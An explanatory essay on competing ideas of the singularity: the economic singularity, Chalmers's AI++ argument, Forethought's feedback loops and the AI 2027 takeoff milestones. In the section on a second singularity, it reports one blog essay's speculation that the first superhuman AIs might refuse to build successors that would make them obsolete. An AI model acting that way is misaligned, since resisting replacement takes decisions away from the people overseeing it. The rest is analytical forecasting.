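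During the pandemic, governments paid millions of people to stay at home, which showed that they can distribute money quickly in an emergency. But the payments cost trillions of dollars, and the discussion paper concludes that governments could not have kept them up for much longer.

Chace's forecast for the economic singularity has moved earlier over the years. In 2015 he expected it within three decades and "well before" the technological singularity. By 2025 he considered 2040 a reasonable date, with the technological singularity only a few years later. The 2026 paper suggests the 2030s and includes a story set in 2033 in which several companies release AI agents with human-level common sense within days of each other. Within months, the agents replace people in most jobs at most companies in the developed world.

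Chace also seems less worried about the owners. In the story, governments bring the AI companies under control, and two owners hand their companies over to the state. The paper presents this as one possible future. In *It would be humanity's biggest ever unforced error*, an episode of the podcast Future Around & Find Out, Chace calls himself an "apocaloptimist" because he thinks full automation could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

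### Missing jobs in 2026

The discussion paper says that the transition has not started, that the largest economies are close to full employment, and that AI is still too unreliable to take over whole jobs at scale. In response to critics who point out that no data support the theory, it says that there were no data on international air travel in 1908 either. The comparison is fair, but supporters of any forecast could make it. It is more useful to ask whether the labour market has since shown any early signs of the transition.

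According to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, a shortfall of about 4.5% (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to slower hiring, not layoffs. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes RAISE US as a nonpartisan organisation, backed by large companies and philanthropies, that helps workers adapt to AI.

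AI is only one possible cause of the fall in white-collar employment. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports their caution, because the fall began only about five months after ChatGPT launched, when few companies could have replaced many people with it.

Job advertisements give slightly clearer evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This makes AI a more plausible cause, though these industries may also be more sensitive to interest rates.

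Call centres are a good place to look for replacement because chatbots can do much of their work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters in which it never was. The change of direction is real but slow. At a decline of about 2% a year, employment would take more than 30 years to halve, whereas American film sales halved about every two years.

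AI's effects also vary by country. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing companies in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and are still growing. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. This growth could coexist with a decline in call centre work in rich countries if some of that work is moving to cheaper ones.

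So far, this looks more like movement between jobs than the disappearance of paid work. In *What’s the truth about the blue-collar job ‘boom’?*, Guastella (2026) discusses another Burning Glass analysis, which found that this may be the best job market in years for Americans without a college education. In *Workforce in motion*, the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. A net gain in jobs may not help workers who cannot make the change.

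None of this refutes Chace, because he expects nearly full employment until shortly before the avalanche. The missing white-collar jobs don't confirm his account either, since he tells people not to expect a gradual loss of jobs in one part of the economy. Testing the theory requires an earlier sign, and the discussion paper asks readers to suggest one. One candidate comes from the paper's own story, in which the main character's job description changes once in one year, twice in the next and four times in the year after that. Researchers could measure how often people's job descriptions change, and check whether pay is rising in jobs that AI cannot do, as the economists' reply predicts. New occupations would be harder to track. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warns that standard statistics can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies.

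### Five, six and seven singularities

Alpini (2015), an engineer, counts at least five singularities in *Does Evolution lead to Singularity?*. He defines a singularity as a point where change is so fast that processes break down and people lose control. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI company Satalia, counts six in *Superintelligence and the Six Singularities*, an episode of the Super Data Science Podcast. He named them after the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors in PESTLE, a business-school checklist.

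| Singularity | What changes | Measure offered |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpini** | | |
| Technological | AI improves itself | None |
| Evolutionary | People redesign their bodies and minds, then use their new abilities to improve the technology | None |
| Ecological | Population, consumption, extinctions and greenhouse gases rise until ecosystems collapse | Several, including carbon dioxide levels |
| Carbon | Demand for oil outruns supply | Oil use per tonne of grain; no threshold |
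| Economic | Growth meets limited resources, while free digital goods and automation upset the economy | Growth of 3% a year |
| **Hulme** | | |
| Political | People lose or gain the ability to tell what is true | None |
| Environmental | People lose or gain control of the ecosystem | None |
| Social | Medicine cures death | None |
| Technological | A machine becomes "a million times smarter" than people | No unit for the million |
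| Legal | Surveillance is everywhere, and its owners can predict behaviour | None |
| Economic | Machines do most human work | None |

Alpini offers the most numbers, but they don't always support his argument. Steady growth of 3% a year is exponential, so it has no finite-time singularity, although it would certainly strain resources. He predicted that by 2050 carbon dioxide would reach two and a half times its highest level in the past 600,000 years, which implies around 750 parts per million (ppm). The level in 2026 is about 430 ppm, and at the recent increase of two or three ppm a year it would reach roughly 500 by 2050, which is dangerous but well below his figure. He also thought in 2015 that crude oil production was probably peaking, and that wind and solar power could not reduce dependence on oil because power stations rarely burn it. World oil supply has grown since then, and electric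 cars now let wind and solar power replace some petrol.

Alpini's economic singularity also differs from Chace's. It is the breakdown of an economic model based on endless growth, and technological unemployment is only one of several causes. A country could go through Alpini's version because it ran short of resources, even if everyone still had a job.

Hulme mostly describes thresholds rather than accelerating trends. He gives each one a good and a bad outcome and says he aims to set out the boundaries of what could happen, not to predict it. This is modest, but it makes the list almost impossible to test. Some of the thresholds could still be measured. For the social singularity, a natural measure would be whether medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year.

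The number of singularities seems to depend on the checklist. Hulme noticed that three terms already in use, the technological, economic and environmental singularities, matched PESTLE headings, and looked for events to fit the other three. By January 2026, according to AI Magazine (2026), he had switched to a longer checklist, STEEPLE, and had seven singularities. The addition was the ethical singularity, which comes when machines become conscious and deserve moral consideration. These may all be important questions, but the headings of a checklist are not evidence that each area of life is approaching a break. Hulme also credits Chace with the economic singularity, and the two are friends who co-founded a company, so Hulme's list is not independent support for Chace.

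### A second singularity within hours

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, reported by The New Atlantis (2009), the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested two successive singularities. He imagined that the first superhuman AIs would run on ordinary digital computers and learn to build quantum ones. Perhaps a few hours after the first singularity, they would create quantum AIs that they themselves could not understand. People would already have lost track by then, so the second event would be a singularity mainly for the first AIs.

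Nielsen had considered the underlying idea much earlier. In a mailing-list message, Nielsen (1998) argued that no ordinary computer that could exist in our universe could simulate even a modest quantum computer. Hanson asked whether this was the kind of incomprehensibility that matters for a singularity, and Nielsen agreed that it was not. Factoring, which quantum computers should do far faster than ordinary ones, illustrates the difference. A person who could never have found the factors of a huge number can still check them by multiplication.

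*Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, a blog essay inspired partly by Nielsen's talk, suggests that the first AIs might refuse to build successors that would make them obsolete. It adds that different countries could reach different singularities at about the same time. One country might enhance human intelligence through genetics while another builds robots, because their laws, cultures and labor shortages differ.

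### Whether the word still means anything

The futurist Michael Anissimov objects that such lists dilute a precise idea, and wants people to keep to the original documents on the Singularity. Vinge's 1993 paper supports him. Vinge wrote that without superhuman intelligence there would be only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and several items on the longer lists fit that description. In a debate in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, a participant called Mez is stricter and would drop the word unless something goes to infinity, a standard that would also exclude Vinge's own Singularity.

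The idea has always been less precise than this objection implies. Von Neumann's remark did not mention machines, and Sandberg found nine meanings in use. Dawson, in *The Six Facets of the Singularity*, observes that any two people who discuss the Singularity think of it differently, and tries to solve this problem by separating the meanings. Clear labels such as "economic singularity" help readers identify the event Chace means, but Alpini uses the same term differently, so labels also need definitions.

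A more practical reply is that separate singularities need separate policies. The economic singularity raises the question of how people will get an income. Wood considers banning the new machines, but thinks this would leave people with worse and more expensive healthcare and education. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson recommends steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Wood prefers to improve how society shares the benefits. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling puts full employment ahead of cash payments, whereas Chace thinks only subsidised jobs will remain.

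None of these policies would help anyone recognise a faked video, limit surveillance or control a superintelligence, so the reply is right that one plan cannot cover everything. However, a government could tax the owners of machines without describing the change as a singularity. The plans may also depend on one another. Hulme suspects that nobody could control a superintelligence. If he is right, and one arrives a few years after paid work ends, as Chace expects, the new system for sharing out income might last only those few years.

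## Stages of an intelligence explosion in AI

Chace and Hulme treat the arrival of superintelligence as one event. People who study the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Good described, more often divide it into stages. They separate human-level machines from superhuman ones, better software from better chips and factories, or automated coding from automated research. Each stage requires different claims to be true, so the process could stop partway.

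### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument so that opponents can say exactly which step they reject. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

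1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than most people who predict a Singularity. He also adds to each premise the condition that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities, as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban could.

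Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside and measures intelligence only by behaviour, since superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whatever went on inside the machine. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By 2025, Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, thought language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of the earlier debate.

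The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that they can easily improve, they will soon get something more intelligent. Machine learning is such a method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Having children is not, and neither is copying a brain, because even a perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the premise looks fairly safe. To reject it, one would have to believe that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit.

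The third premise is the most doubtful. It relies on Good's argument that each machine could design a better one. That argument works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even infinitely many generations add only about 21% in total.

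Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

He also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires only that one ability improves itself, as programming might, and that other abilities rise with it. Scientific ability might rise with programming, for example, even if wisdom or happiness did not.

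### Whether growth would last

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to what is supposed to happen next, which is fast growth that continues through several factors of ten. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

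- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to fewer than one in the 2000s.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program instantaneous, the program runs only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits are getting close. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
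- Computing power gives poor returns. Exponential increases in it have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding.

Thorstad also rejects the Turing example because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He also doubts that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average. These criticisms seem right, and the proportionality thesis needs better evidence than this example.

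Some of that evidence comes from research on how fast technologies improve. An intelligence explosion can continue even as ideas become harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. When AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. Forethought therefore asks how many times a technology's performance doubles when research effort doubles once. If it doubles more than once, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

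Thorstad's own example of Moore's law does well on this test. He reports that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace must have taken about 18 times the research effort, or just over four doublings. The number of transistors per chip doubled roughly 21 times in those years, about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought gives the same figure for hardware, though it expects a lower one when only the thinking increases and not the equipment.

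For software, the figure is much closer to the borderline. Forethought estimates it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what that range would mean if the first doubling of AI's efficiency took four months, computing power stayed fixed, and improvements took effect immediately.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Time for second doubling | Time for fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
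| 0.4 | 11 months | 21 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 3.6 | 2.4 months | 16 days |

So the data are consistent with both a rapid explosion and one that ends almost immediately. Thorstad could fairly add that these estimates, like the Turing example, describe only the early part of the curve.

His point about chess is weaker. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, a chess rating is a logarithmic measure of a player's strength. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. This reply doesn't obviously work for weather forecasts, and it doesn't address bottlenecks.

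### Software, chips and factories

If work on software alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, other kinds of work might. The table compares Forethought's three feedback loops, with rough estimates for each loop separately in the last two columns.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
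| Chip technology | Research at firms that design chips or make chip-making equipment | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ |

AI companies will probably automate their own research first because it takes place entirely on computers, they can see exactly how their staff do it, and they can generate the data they need to train AI to do it. Chip research is more varied and needs physical experiments, and specialists often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeships. Automating chip production also requires capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

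The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. If robots do all the work of making robots and chips, doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which new ones are made, and better designs add to that growth. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance for all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation, wars and other human obstacles.

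"Room to grow" is the factor by which each loop could raise effective computing power before it reached physical limits. A 1,000-fold increase has recently produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software could therefore provide about four such jumps, chip technology two more, and chip production nearly two, or up to five if people captured all the Sun's energy. The software figure is especially uncertain. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn, and that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain. Multiplying these gives a factor of 10¹², but Forethought's summary gives 10¹³.

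Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only once AI and robots do all the work, including building the factories. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold and shortens the delays in making chips, so progress never noticeably slows. The bumpy one is itself a sequence of two explosions. Software first improves about a thousandfold within a short time, then progress slows, and a second explosion begins later with better chips and more factories.

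The loops also differ in who would control them. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably one or two American companies. Making better chips would require help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that included factories might favour China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly.

The size of the speedup in AI progress is a separate question from whether progress would keep accelerating. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in 2025 that automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

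### Research and industry at machine speed

Progress in other technologies would speed up too. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. This is because the number of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold a year and each system needs a tenth as much computing power as the year before. If AI did as much research as people in one year and these trends continued, total research would be 13 times as large a year later, and AI would do nearly all of it. On this basis, the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

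Ten times as many researchers do not make ten times as many discoveries. Mathematics and computer science, which require little except thought, would speed up much more than particle physics and drug development, which require slow and expensive experiments. Human decisions might not speed up at all. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, leaders would have had about 31 hours instead of 13 days to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis.

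Physical industry would follow. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides its expansion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, atomic-scale machines make almost anything that physics allows. This expansion would start later than the one in AI because physical work is more varied and there is less data on how people do it. It would also be slower, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

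Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs. The threefold estimate may be too high because it comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and the best firms probably also have better machines.

The speed of the second stage depends on how quickly robots can multiply. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest a doubling time of about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry and also concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

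Robots would also become cheaper with practice. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. In less than six years there would be about 33,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take 11 days. The shortest doubling time might eventually be a few days, since fruit flies can double their numbers that quickly in ideal conditions.

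A doubling time of days or weeks would be a new growth mode of the kind Hanson predicted, but it depends on the supply of land and raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources will not slow growth much, because people have always found substitutes. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, however, scarce land slows growth considerably. A fast start is therefore easier to defend than continued acceleration.

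### How long each round takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* asks when this kind of feedback leads to a finite-time singularity and when it merely produces very fast growth. It starts with a standard economic model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, the labour available is the computing power C multiplied by A, so that

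A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, growth is exponential if λ equals β. If λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic, because the extra AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the same test as Forethought's, since λ/β is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort.

In the equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help with research. The paper calls the time for one complete round the generation time. If A′ = A², with A starting at 2 and time in years, A reaches infinity after six months. With a generation time of one year, A instead rises by A² once a year, going from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million in four years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

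A singularity occurs only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their total gain grows without limit. The table gives four examples, where n is the round number.

| Length of round n, in years | What happens to A in round n | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises by A² | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Rises by 1/n | Yes, after about 100 years |
| 1/2ⁿ | Rises by 1 | Yes, after one year |

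A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough, however large the gains are. If they do, even tiny and shrinking gains can produce one.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and from then on their speed doubles every three months. According to the paper, such a minimum is very likely, because even perfect researchers would have to wait for training runs or factories.

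This suggests a different set of stages. Progress is exponential while people do the research, and its growth rate rises as AI takes over and shortens each round of research. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some limit. On this view, only the second stage has the rising growth rate that people associate with a singularity.

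The paper also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would grow about 310-fold in a year without approaching a singularity, though it might seem to be heading for infinity. No measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on the whole curve. This supports Thorstad's complaint about local evidence, but it also means that a temporary slowdown would not prove him right.

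Some measures can even reach infinity harmlessly. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from nearly 100% to 100%. The same warning in the paper applies to the research organisation METR's popular measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

Even so, an intelligence explosion could still be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast, the curve of progress would keep the same shape, but the world would have to cope with a decade's worth of progress every year.

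### The milestones of AI 2027

The best-known timetable for these stages is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies race to automate their own research. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives four milestones and measures the speed-up by comparing progress in AI algorithms with what human researchers would achieve without AI.

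| Milestone | Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | All coding for AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | All other thinking in AI research, at the level of the best researchers or above | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | AI research, far better than any human | 250 |
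| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | Every mental task, far better than any human | 2,000 |

The first speed-up is only fivefold because coding is one part of the work. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If coding took 80% of the time and became instantaneous, research would go five times as fast.

The later figures are much harder to believe. At a speed-up of 2,000, one day would bring more than five years of progress. Forethought reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. At 2,000 times that rate, software would use up all twelve of Forethought's factors of ten in less than a week, but training a single model now takes about three months. The comparison is rough, because human researchers would make slower progress near the limits too. Even so, the last two milestones would probably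 be further apart than the scenario allows.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised their forecasting model to include the time needed to train an AI model before a software improvement can take effect, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely.

The forecasters have also moved their dates, both earlier and later. When the AI 2027 scenario came out, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had progressed about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that pace, the stages from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%.

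Their main forecast is now for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Halstead is more cautious and gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

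Lifland and colleagues explain their preferred method with a simple calculation. They estimate the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thinks that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark the arrival of the automated coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the arrival in May 2028.

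The main weakness of this method is its starting point, the current speed-up from AI. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, but a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other assumptions unchanged, a current speed-up of 4 would bring the date forward to September 2027, and one of 1.2 would put it back to May 2029. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

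AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than most other forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The public, AI researchers and people with the best record of predicting world events had all underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies had generally overestimated it, by a small amount. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

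### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is passing human ability at different times in different tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month later, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated robot. The best model, also from OpenAI, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models built specifically for robots may do better, but a 39% failure rate would be too high for factory work.

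This gap makes Chalmers's AI and AI+ hard to date, because both terms depend on ranking machines and people on one scale. His alternative version of the argument works better here, because an explosion can begin when AI becomes good enough at the work that improves AI, even if it still struggles to move a robot's arms. The gap also fits the order that Forethought and Davidson and Hadshar expect, with mental work first and physical work later.

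*AI 2027* puts superhuman coding before superhuman research, partly because research also needs good judgement about which experiments to run. That order looks less secure given preliminary results, cited by Lifland and colleagues, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this kind of judgement on tasks with checkable answers. If that result holds more widely, the two milestones could arrive close together.

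Coding shows that a stage can advance far without producing the expected results. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. The companies may still need engineers to decide what to build and to check that it works, so they don't necessarily have automated coders. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that people did not download more software.

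Thorstad's bottlenecks would produce this pattern. If the tasks that AI sped up made up about 36% of the effort behind a release, making them 2.8 times as fast would produce 30% more releases. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. However, ordinary software is a poor guide to AI research in one respect, because a software company depends on customer demand, whereas an AI company can use a better model in its own research even if nobody else wants it. The study therefore casts more doubt on a sudden transformation of the economy than on a software explosion inside a few companies.

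Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes two possibilities. In one, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough inside a company sets off an intelligence explosion. In the other, AI first speeds up much of the economy, which gives people time to get used to it. AI's small effect on economic growth fits the first possibility better so far, though AI is already too prominent for an explosion to surprise everyone.

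One policy proposal depends on dividing progress into steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the terms of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the wait would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a singularity but not very fast growth. If a round now takes three months, the wait would cut the number of rounds from four a year to about two. If AI shortened a round to a week, the effect would be far larger, with companies completing only four or five rounds a year instead of 52.

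The rule would need a clear definition of a "much stronger" model. Companies can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools, sometimes in only days. Forethought cites estimates that such changes can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times as much computing power. If the rule ignored them, much progress could continue during the wait.

Any effort to prevent an intelligence explosion would also have to apply to rivals abroad. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power might then produce one first.

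## Surges and gradual change without a threshold

Dividing an intelligence explosion into stages requires thresholds between them, such as the point when AI takes over research. Some writers expect equally large changes without any clear threshold. The philosopher Max More expects surges, in which one technology after another speeds up and later slows down. Sam Altman expects a singularity so gradual that people will mostly get used to it. If either is right, the Singularity may not begin on any particular day, which would make it harder to decide when to act.

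### More's surges

Max More is a leading figure in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. In 1998 he joined an online discussion of Vinge's paper on the Singularity. He had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence, but he questioned Vinge's expectations that superintelligence would quickly follow and that the world would be transformed within weeks or even hours.

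On the first, More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. Machines that thought like people, only faster, would still need better ideas and would still have to wait for experiments. He found it curious that Vinge's audiences mostly doubted human-level AI rather than the jump that was supposed to follow. Yudkowsky replied to this remark in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*. On the second, More argued that a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work.

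The first argument has aged badly, because AI companies routinely redesign their models and try out the new versions a few months later, which nobody can do with a human brain. The second has held up better, since AI in 2026 has raised programmers' activity far more than the number of programs they release.

Vinge answered by reducing his claim to two parts. People would probably create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued, and progress after that would be harder to understand than any before it. The takeoff could be "hard" or "soft", though he thought a very hard one most likely. Hanson, who had organised the discussion, complained that "singularity" now meant little more than big changes after the arrival of superhuman minds. Under such a loose definition, More's surge could also be a Singularity, and More and Vinge disagreed mainly about its speed.

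More later called the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", according to 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012). He thought the idea wrongly assumed that different technologies would converge and take off at the same pace. He expected either a surge that might trail off or several surges. He also drew up ten scenarios, ranging from technological decline to faster-than-exponential growth. They cover five degrees of change, each both under central direction and as the result of many independent choices. Surges are the degree just below the full Singularity.

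More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with a series that includes *The Non-Singular Singularity*. He separates accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, much as Yudkowsky did with his three schools, and asks whether people could keep accelerating change and avoid the other two. The question is useful because most arguments about the Singularity treat the three together.

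One reader doubted that change was accelerating at all. American productivity grew by 110% from 1950 to 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020 (about 1.7% a year). In what appears to be his reply, More accepts that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential and that economic growth shows no sign yet of speeding up. He adds that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead. That is a fair answer, but it means the productivity figures can't be used as evidence against their view.

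### Whether slow technologies hold back fast ones

More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, found that they agreed on more than they had expected. More distinguished three meanings of the word:

- A wall, beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future.
- A runaway AI that leaves people behind.
- A surge, a historically brief passage from the human condition to something very different.

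In a surge, the pace of change need not approach infinity. People could be at different stages at the same time, and very long lives might arrive before superintelligence. Kurzweil replied to More that a surge was just what his own exponential curves implied. Their predicted dates were also close, with More's best guess around the middle of the century and Kurzweil's at 2045.

More thought that technologies and societies would advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". Kurzweil agreed that the rates would differ, but not that the slower would hold back the faster. He noted that some farmers still plough with oxen, and that this has not slowed down Intel. He compared cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. For example, he said, restrictions on stem cell research had pushed scientists to look for ways of converting one type of cell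 directly into another.

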